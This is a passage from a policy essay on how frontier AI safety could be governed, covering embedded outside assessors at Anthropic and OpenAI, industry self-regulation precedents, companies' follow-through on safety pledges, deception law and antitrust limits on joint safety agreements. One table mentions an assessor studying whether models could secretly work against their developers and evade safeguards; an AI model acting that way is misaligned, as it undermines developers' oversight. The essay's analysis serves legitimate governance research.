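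How much of the harm falls on outsiders depends on the danger. A common minimum is therefore more useful for testing whether a model helps with biological weapons, which mostly harm people other than the developer's customers, than for testing whether an agent deletes those customers' files.

### Formal and real authority

A central body with the right to decide may still have little influence. In "Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who knows too little to judge a proposal will usually approve what a better-informed subordinate recommends.

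Suppose a central body can block releases but learns enough to judge a model for itself only 30% of the time. Otherwise, it follows the recommendation of the developer, which understands its own model 90% of the time. The central body then effectively decides in 30% of cases and the developer in 63%. In the other 7%, neither knows whether the model is safe.

More staff and better access might raise the central body's chance of understanding the model to 60%. But Aghion and Tirole pointed out that subordinates who expect to be overruled have less reason to investigate. If the developer's chance fell from 90% to 50% as a result, then in 20% of cases neither would understand the model, almost three times as many as before. A real developer would probably not cut its effort that much, since it needs to understand its models to sell them, but it might still leave the less profitable safety questions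 to the central body.

Britain's AI Security Institute faced the information problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed a flaw in the model's safeguards and confirmed the fix with its own tests, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe. A legal right to block the release would have given the institute a reason to demand access, but the institute could not have used that right well without properly testing the final version.

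### Several overlapping centres

Elinor Ostrom, whose work on shared resources bears on how testers ration their time, also studied American police forces. In the 1960s and 1970s, many reformers wanted to merge the dozens of small forces around large cities. Ostrom and her colleagues compared small communities near Indianapolis that had their own police with similar neighbourhoods served by the much larger city force. People in the small communities generally reported better service. In later work on 80 metropolitan areas, the researchers found that forces often divided the work, with small ones patrolling the streets and larger agencies running crime laboratories and training recruits for many forces.

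She called such an arrangement polycentric, meaning that it has several decision-making centres that overlap but remain independent. Each can try its own methods and learn from the others, and if one fails, the rest can continue. The AI Safety Fund lacked this protection when the only organisation managing it closed.

AI testing already has several centres, including company safety teams, METR, Apollo and government institutes. It is harder to run than policing because developers, unlike neighbouring police forces, compete for customers and may hide mistakes from one another. One company's mistake can also harm people anywhere, while a bad patrol mostly affects its own streets. Overlapping centres therefore need a duty to share findings, which the police forces Ostrom studied could more easily do without.

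Money has not gone mainly to a central body either. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, more than 20 times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue for fiscal 2025. METR says on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, although developers have given it access to models and let it use them for free.

### Embedded assessors at Anthropic

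Developers have so far taken a decentralised approach, in which each company chooses the embedded assessors it admits. When Amodei proposed embedded assessors on 12 September 2026, he compared them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks and can see the banks' data and question their staff, as Holland & Knight note. Altman made a matching promise of "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

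Anthropic announced its programme on 15 October. Six METR employees received desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

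Other assessors get less. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, describes three levels:

- Assessors at the first level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks, is at this level.
- Assessors at the second level receive more information and can publish without approval, apart from redactions that they may challenge.
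- Assessors at the third level, so far only METR, have access like an employee's and similar publication rights.

Anthropic withholds the design of its models because assessors may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team sees. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but METR may be unable to use a lesson from Anthropic at OpenAI until that lesson is published. Each developer would then depend on METR's methods without fully benefiting from what METR learns at the other.

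The team may also be too small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, and that just keeping up with the company's internal documents would take most of their time. He noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established practice.

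### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company:

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Free to set its own priorities within that run |
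| Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | Six weeks, without pay |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Training runs and undesired behaviour | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. It said the assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

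The assessors have much less access than employees do. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. They also cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale. She told NPR, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, that staff help outsiders find their blind spots.

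Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will give the complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

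These terms are still better than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. Apollo says that OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Critics mostly compared the programme with Altman's promise. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had fired from its safety staff, called that promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mother Jones objected that OpenAI approves individual assessors and gives each organisation different terms. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but noted that none of them would check whether OpenAI followed its own safety practices. This matters to a voluntary body because rivals that had agreed on a practice would want to know whether OpenAI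 was following it.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors could ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

The disagreement spread to the assessors in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had taken the assessment to cover one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, which covered the company's largest training run of its kind, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused. Researchers at Nightingale expected Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

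In Aghion and Tirole's terms, embedded assessors have no formal authority because they cannot stop a release. They may gain some real authority if they know enough to contradict the company in public. OpenAI's limits on staff contact reduce what they know, and its redactions can remove the evidence they would need to convince others.

### What to centralise and what to leave to firms

A central body is best placed to do work that every developer needs in the same form, such as defining thresholds, setting a minimum level of testing and passing on warnings. It is also best placed to run expensive trials whose results concern more than one company's models, such as the eight-week laboratory study of novices.

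Each firm is well placed to monitor its own training runs, guard its models against theft and investigate strange behaviour, because these tasks require daily access to its systems and quick decisions. Outsiders can examine this work from inside the company, but a distant central body could not do the work itself. A voluntary body would also have to leave each release decision to the developer, because a developer that disagreed could resign from the body.

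Testing for the most dangerous capabilities is worth doing both centrally and at each developer. In the earlier example, a developer that used both the central tester and its own would miss the hazard 2% of the time (0.1 × 0.2), even without sharing findings with other developers. If the developers' testers shared their findings, the figure would fall to 0.08%. Both calculations assume independent errors, so the developers' testers should use different methods from the central one. The total cost would be 18, compared with 6 for the central tester alone.

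Developers now choose their own assessors, but a central body could do this better. It could keep a list of qualified organisations and assign them to companies, so that an assessor's next assignment would not depend on a developer's goodwill. The assessors would still work inside the company, where the information is. The central body could also set minimum terms for access to staff and messages, and for publication. It could start from AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' working conditions that the AI Evaluator Forum has published. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the terms of its pilot at OpenAI.

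## Whether members keep their promises without legal penalties

If an embedded assessor discovers that a developer has broken an agreed practice, little changes unless the developer faces consequences. A voluntary body cannot fine a firm that would rather resign than pay, so it has to rely on the firm's reputation, on contracts the firm has signed, and on outsiders who care whether the firm complies.

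### What can make a breach costly

- Publicity: the body names a member that broke its promise. The member may lose customers, job applicants and the goodwill of lawmakers, but only if outsiders understand what it did wrong.
- Peer pressure: other members confront the firm in private. Its executives lose face among people they will meet again, and rivals may stop sharing useful information with it.
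- Certification: an outside auditor refuses or withdraws a certificate. This hurts if buyers insist on the certificate, as many American shops do with the safety mark on electrical goods.
- Loss of membership: an expelled firm loses the body's services and the respectability of belonging. It also stops paying dues, so those benefits have to be worth more than the dues.
- Contract penalties: a member agrees in advance to pay a set sum or forfeit a deposit. American courts usually enforce such a term if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the damage, but not if its purpose is to punish.
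- Insurers' and customers' demands: an insurer charges more or refuses cover, or a customer cancels. Card companies use contracts in this way to make shops protect card data.

The penalty needed to deter a breach depends on how likely the body is to detect it. Suppose a developer would earn an extra $20 million by skipping a test and releasing its model early. If the body catches half of such breaches, the penalty has to exceed $40 million to make skipping the test unprofitable on average. If it catches one in ten, the penalty has to exceed $200 million. Better inspection can therefore deter breaches as effectively as a much larger deposit, and rivals are more likely to agree to the inspection.

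### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989, the industry's main US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes that every member had to adopt.

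The codes covered more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. For example, a company had to work towards "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but could choose its own target. Each year it assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled nobody in the programme's first decade.

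In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox asked whether members cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. US law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so the researchers could follow 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The programme grew from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then estimated how much a plant would normally release given its size and branch of the industry. A plant's score was the difference between that estimate and its actual releases, and a company's score was the average of its plants' scores.

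Companies that polluted more than others in their branch were more likely to belong to the programme. Large and well-known companies were also more likely to belong, presumably because they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. After 1990, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the period, but companies outside the programme accounted for the faster cuts after 1990.

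This does not prove that membership slowed companies down. If a firm with old, dirty plants joined because it needed advice, it would probably have improved slowly anyway, and a simple comparison with non-members would make the programme look less effective than it was. The comparison would make the programme look more effective than it was if the firms that joined were already planning to clean up. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But that method relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them.

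Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, approached the selection problem differently, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They used conditions at a company's other plants to help predict whether it would join the programme. If regulators put pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey, the company has more reason to join, but that pressure should not directly change what its plant in Louisiana releases. Any link between predicted membership and pollution in Louisiana is then more likely to come from the programme itself.

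Their working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered 2,735 of these plants and found that members did not reduce their pollution per employee relative to similar non-members. In several versions of the calculation, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee was 7–9% higher. The average plant cut this figure by about 6% a year, so joining would have cancelled roughly a year of progress. The method assumes that a cleaner process at one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up the company's others, which may not always be true.

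The programme seems to have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used a similar method on 2,963 plants and found that membership reduced accidents by roughly two thirds. A plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while the neighbours breathe most of the pollution. A code without penalties may be enough when a firm mainly needs to learn how to protect itself.

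The association changed the programme after the first findings. Its representative replied in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the association had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. From 2005, every member had to obtain independent certification of its whole management system. Both pollution studies use data from before that change, so neither can show whether certification worked. Certifying that a company has a procedure for reducing waste also does not show that the company produces less waste.

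In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King writes that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members. He adds that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear operators set up a much stricter body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, and every operator joined. The title of *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of INPO by the political scientist Joseph Rees, refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could shut them all down.

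INPO inspects plants itself instead of relying on self-assessment. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other operators spends roughly two weeks at each plant. The team watches people work, compares what they do with INPO's standards, and rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

At a yearly meeting, INPO's president reviewed the plants' ratings in front of the operators' chief executives. Rees thought this was one of the institute's strongest tools. A chief executive with a badly rated plant had to face colleagues who knew that an accident there could ruin them too, and who understood nuclear power well enough to see through excuses.

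A bad rating also costs money. The operators jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. An operator that resigned from INPO would therefore have to insure its very expensive equipment elsewhere.

INPO can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that can close a plant. King and Lenox, quoting Rees, call the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO keeps its plant reports from the public but lets the NRC see them. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice chosen to reveal its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

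At Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure worked only after the regulator stepped in. INPO, the industry's voluntary safety body, criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room, and the owner needed the commission's permission to restart it. INPO's president then told the owner's board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's two top executives left the following year.

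A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by 2000. It is hard to say how much of this improvement INPO achieved, because all operators joined at about the same time, leaving no non-members for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that self-regulation in concentrated industries usually has this problem.

There are also other explanations. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and stationed inspectors at the plants. Deregulation of electricity markets in the 1990s gave many owners a stronger financial incentive to keep reactors running. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, since its inspectors dealt with the everyday operating habits that had contributed to the 1979 accident, but nobody has separated its effect from those of the other changes.

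INPO also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had taken years, and neither its inspectors nor the government's had noticed it.

### How frontier AI compares

| | Responsible Care before outside certification | INPO | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Members assessed themselves | Regular visits by a team from the institute and other operators | Some developers admit assessors, on terms that each developer negotiates |
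| Sanctions | Mild peer pressure | Ratings before other chief executives, higher premiums, referral to the regulator | No published penalties |
| Shared liability | Damage to the industry's reputation | Damage to reputation, plus a legal duty to help pay for others' accidents | Damage to the industry's reputation |
| Threat of regulation | Environmental laws, but no regulator enforced the codes | A regulator able to close a plant | Strong in some countries, uncertain in the United States |

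AI developers have made the most progress on inspection. METR's staff at Anthropic can see much more than a chemical company's self-assessment would have shown. But nobody rates all developers on one scale, and a developer can refuse to reappoint an assessor it dislikes. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could help. Stan reports that it would certify outside auditors and set standards for reporting incidents.

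Its founders have not said what it could do to a member that failed an audit. The strongest penalty might come from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which develop their own models but also sell other companies' models through their cloud services. They could refuse to carry a model without a certificate. That would badly hurt a smaller developer but hardly affect Google, and competition authorities might see the refusal as a boycott.

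No mutual insurer backs the voluntary AI bodies. Insurers have no reason to inspect risks they do not cover, and in late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies.

Nuclear operators also share liability by law. If an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owner of every other reactor in the country has to contribute, with a cap of more than $150 million per reactor. AI developers could create a version of this by contract. If six of them agreed to split the cost of any member's accident equally, a $600 million accident would cost each $100 million, so each would have good reason to check what the other five were doing. But the developer that had the accident would pay only a sixth of the cost, so the agreement could make members less careful unless it charged riskier members more.

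The US government has shown that it can stop an AI model. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release in June. But the department acted on national security grounds and has no general duty to back up the industry's own standards. A developer that ignored a bad rating from a voluntary body would have less to fear from the government than a nuclear plant operator has from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

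Competition also makes the nuclear example harder to copy. In INPO's early years, most operators were regulated local monopolies. They could admit a weakness to one another without losing customers and could usually recover the cost of safety improvements through electricity prices, both of which are harder for AI developers.

### What AI developers did with their pledges

Developers faced no penalties for breaking their public promises to governments, so those promises offer the closest test of how these companies behave when nobody can punish them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 or later. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company paid outsiders to report flaws, and answered them from what the companies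 had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the team then settled the rest.

The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but several companies got full marks because they made no models that produce either.

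A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment. Companies may have good reasons not to describe their security, and most of the commitments did not require them to publish anything, so a zero does not show whether a company broke a commitment or kept it without saying so. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report what they have done, for example six months after they sign.

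The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the others. The Forum may have helped, since members earned a point for the channel it gives them to share information about risks. But as with Responsible Care, the comparison cannot show that membership caused the gap. The Forum admits companies that already have safety procedures, and its members are among the richest companies in the group.

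At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks describing which risks would be intolerable and what the company would do about them. Four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its own thresholds.

Many companies failed to publish the frameworks they had promised, even though publication is easy to check. In February 2025, when the frameworks were due, the watchdog group The Midas Project judged that most of the original signatories had failed to keep at least part of the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that by that November, eight of the twenty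 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had still published nothing. They kept their status as signatories.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies did publish against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework earned less credit for saying a company "may consider" a measure than for saying it "will" take it. The median score was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the weakness was in areas where better methods were already known.

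These scores measure what a company promised, not whether it kept its promises. The researchers also mention that xAI clearly broke its word when it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that describes a model's tests, after promising in its framework to share such results.

In the Future of Life Institute's broader index, seven reviewers graded nine companies in July 2026 on 37 indicators, using evidence up to early June. The table shows the index's grades beside the two earlier scores for the Forum's members and xAI.

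| Developer | White House commitments, evidence to end of 2024 | Strength of published framework, 2025 | Overall safety grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

The index's most important finding for a voluntary body is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. The institute is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks and that several reviewers share its concerns. But anyone can compare the old and new versions of a company's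 policy, so this finding depends less on the reviewers' opinions than the grades do.

The studies suggest that developers usually keep promises that cost little or help to sell the product, but rewrite expensive ones before they have to break them. A voluntary body could make rewriting harder by requiring notice, a published reason and the other members' consent. Without such rules, a company can avoid the bad publicity of breaking a strict promise by first replacing it with a vague one.

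Outsiders have difficulty verifying whether companies keep their commitments, according to a 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report. The update, summarised in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*, also found that companies' implementation of their frameworks can be mixed.

### When a broken promise counts as deception

No US law requires a company to keep every public promise, but federal law prohibits deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. The commission does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

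It has often used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. A developer could face a similar case if it falsely claimed to have tested a model for help with biological weapons, or to still hold a voluntary body's certificate after losing it. A voluntary body can therefore give its standards some legal force by having each member state publicly that it follows them.

State law can apply more broadly. In the 1990s, Nike publicly denied that workers making its shoes suffered poor conditions, and Marc Kasky, a Californian, sued the company for false advertising. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that such statements could count as commercial speech, which has less protection than political speech. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million. A developer's claims about its safety practices resemble Nike's because both concern how a company behaves rather than what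 its product does.

The remedy has serious gaps. A company that announces a new policy before acting on it has usually deceived nobody, so the law would not have stopped developers from withdrawing their promises to pause. Proving that a company broke a promise to do something "as appropriate" is also hard. The White House Accord would pose the same problem, since it uses "should" throughout, according to the newsletter AI Central. A promise that mainly protects people who aren't customers may not have affected what any customer bought.

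Penalties for a first offence are often mild. The FTC usually obtains an order telling the company to stop, and can seek large fines only if the company violates that order. Facebook agreed to such an order over privacy in 2011 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it. In 2021, the Supreme Court made it harder for the FTC to recover customers' money. Investigations take years, while developers replace their models within months.

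The commission nevertheless revealed on 30 September 2026 that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers, according to AI Central. The investigation covers what the companies disclosed about incidents and how they contained their agents. The commission plans to compel executives to answer questions and to seek evidence from METR. An assessor's findings could therefore become evidence against the company that let it in, which gives developers a reason to allow assessors less access.

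The threat of a deception case may also lead cautious companies to promise less. California has tried to prevent this with a law that requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. These developers cannot avoid legal risk by publishing nothing, but they still write their own frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

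## What competition law lets rivals agree on

Competition law may forbid rival developers from exchanging some of the promises that would make them safer. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains someone, so the Supreme Court reads the law as banning only unreasonable restraints.

Courts decide whether an agreement is unreasonable in one of two ways, as Holland & Knight explains. They condemn some agreements "per se", meaning without asking what effect the agreement had or why the companies made it. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement substantially harmed competition. The companies can then point to a benefit for competition,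 such as a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

If four developers agreed to charge at least $25 a month for their chatbots, they would lose in court even if they had a good reason. A court would look at the effect on the market if they instead paid for a safety test together and each decided for itself how to use it. The difference matters because companies that lose a private antitrust case owe three times the damage, and the winner can collect the whole sum from any one of them.

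The ban on restraining trade covers only agreements, so it does not stop a developer from slowing down alone, as several did in 2026. (A separate section of the Act forbids monopolisation, which a company can commit by itself.) But an agreement does not have to be written or secret. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (which recent reports call SpaceXAI) on behalf of subscribers across the country. According to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), they argue that the companies largely made their pact in public on 12 September, when Amodei called for a slowdown and the heads of the other three endorsed it. The article also reports that the plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down together, but not to a company doing so by its own decision.

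The suit looks weak so far. Praising a rival's essay is not obviously a commitment, and Altman and Musk each endorsed only part of the plan. The subscribers would also have to show that they received worse models as a result. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in a case against Google, where a judge dismissed consumers' claims for lack of evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. Still, the developers have to pay lawyers to fight the suit, and other companies may become more careful about what they say.

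A promise to slow down if rivals do the same is legally riskier than an unconditional one, because it could be seen as an invitation to collude. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that makes such an invitation, even if no competitor accepts.

### Six joint safety acts, from low to high risk

- Sharing technical threat data: a warning about a jailbreak reveals nothing about prices or release plans, and each company can use it to improve its own product. The risk rises if the warning also tells rivals when the affected model will go on sale.
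- Funding research: a common fund adds work that each member might not have paid for, and members can still do their own research. It becomes risky if they agree to stop competing research.
- Writing test standards: a common test helps customers compare products, but its authors can write it to suit their own models or keep out a competitor, as the steel companies did with plastic conduit.
- Refusing to deal with firms that fail a standard: the group now uses its market power to push a competitor out, which may be a boycott.
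- Agreeing release dates: customers wait longer for a product, and the companies no longer compete to offer it first.
- Limiting training: the companies stop competing to improve their models at all. Customers have no new product to set against the loss, and may never know what they would have had.

Courts could condemn either of the last two outright, so ranking them is a matter of judgement. Developers can at least keep improving a model while its release is delayed.

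A case against American carmakers shows how low-risk cooperation can become high-risk. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had used a joint research programme on pollution-control devices to delay fitting them to cars. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. A joint AI research fund would invite the same accusation if its members discussed how soon each planned to adopt the results.

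In 1961, the Supreme Court allowed a suit over a refusal to deal to go ahead. The American Gas Association had refused its seal of approval to a ceramic gas burner made by Radiant Burners, and gas suppliers in the association would not provide gas for it. Radiant Burners alleged that the tests were not objective and that its competitors had influenced them. In 1985, the court limited outright condemnation of such boycotts mainly to groups with market power or control over something competitors need. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have good reason to worry about that condition if they jointly refused to offer uncertified models on their cloud services.

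AI developers have one argument against courts condemning a training limit outright. Courts usually do that only to kinds of agreement they know well, and no court has much experience with companies that slow research because the product might be dangerous. A judge might therefore agree to weigh the limit's effects. The developers would then have to explain how it helps competition, which the Supreme Court has made hard to do.

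### Why safety is a weak defence

In the 1970s, the National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics barred members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work, making bridges and buildings less safe.

The Supreme Court rejected this defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). It held that whether price competition made buildings dangerous was irrelevant, because under the rule of reason courts judge an agreement by whether it helps or harms competition, and Congress had already decided that competition was good. Companies that think competition is harmful in their industry have to make that argument to Congress.

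The argument for pacing AI is very close to the engineers' argument. In both cases, rivals cut corners because they fear losing business, and strangers may be hurt. The court refused to weigh the danger at all, so it does not help much that an AI disaster could be far worse than a collapsed bridge.

The decision left room for safety agreements that make competition work better. The court said that professional rules could lawfully promote competition, and a rule against deceptive bids might be an example. A common safety test could similarly let buyers compare models they cannot judge for themselves, so that developers compete on safety as well as price. This defence works for a published test but not for a training limit, which gives buyers no information and reduces their choice.

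Some lower courts have been more flexible. In 1993, a federal appeals court told a trial judge to consider the social benefits of an agreement among universities to coordinate financial aid so that more of it went to poor students. But the universities also argued that the agreement widened students' choice, which is a benefit to competition, so a developer relying on that case would take a considerable risk.

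### The routes to legal protection

Companies can reduce their legal risk in several ways, but most of the existing ones give little help with a slowdown.

| Route | What companies get | Protection from private lawsuits | Would it cover a training limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Courts weigh effects, and damages are lower after notice | Partial | No |
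| Business review letter | The Justice Department says that it does not plan to sue | None, though courts may find it persuasive | Unlikely |
| 2014 cybersecurity statement | General guidance on sharing threats | None, though courts may find it persuasive | No |
| Defense Production Act | A defence in court | Strong, within the approved agreement | Possibly, if the government sponsored it |
| Exemption proposed in 2026 | A defence in court | Strong, if companies can prove their purpose | Yes, after notice |

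#### The National Cooperative Research and Production Act

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 to cover joint research, and extended it to joint production in 1993 and to standards organisations in 2004. The Act requires courts to judge a qualifying venture by its effects on competition instead of treating it as automatically illegal. This applies even if the venture has not notified the antitrust agencies.

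A venture can also limit the damages it might owe by notifying the government. If it names its members and describes its aims to the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of its founding agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only the actual damage, plus interest and legal costs. A venture that cost customers $100 million would then owe about $100 million instead of $300 million. The government publishes a notice of the venture, which makes its existence public.

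Members can still lose a lawsuit, and a court can still order them to stop. The law does not cover exchanges of information about prices, sales or costs unless the research requires them. It also does not cover agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture, unless members need the restriction to protect the venture's secrets. The law could therefore cover a joint laboratory for safety tests, but not a promise by its members to limit their own training.

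The 2004 extension protects a standards organisation but not the companies that take part in it, so Google could still owe triple damages over a standard for which the organisation owed only single damages. The organisation must also work by consensus, as Circular A-119 describes it. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI probably would not qualify for the protection if it let its three founders decide everything.

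#### Review letters and the 2014 statement

A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge it. If the answer is favourable, the department issues a business review letter saying it does not currently intend to sue. The company has to ask before carrying out the plan, and the department normally publishes both the request and its reply. The department can still sue later, and the letter does not bind the FTC, state governments or private plaintiffs. The FTC can give similar advice in an advisory opinion.

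The Justice Department used such a letter in 2000 to approve an electricity research institute's plan for sharing cybersecurity information. The institute had promised to exclude prices and other commercially sensitive details. In April 2014, the department and the FTC applied the same reasoning to every industry. According to Mondaq, the agencies said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covered technical material such as the signs of an attack and ways to block it.

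The statement fits the Frontier Model Forum's exchange of jailbreaks well, but it fits warnings about a rival's unreleased capabilities less well, since a developer could use those warnings to plan its own product. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further than the agencies by letting companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. But a long-term renewal of that law was stuck in Congress in June 2026, according to the news site ArcaMax. The law also may not cover a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, since that is not obviously a cyber threat.

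#### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

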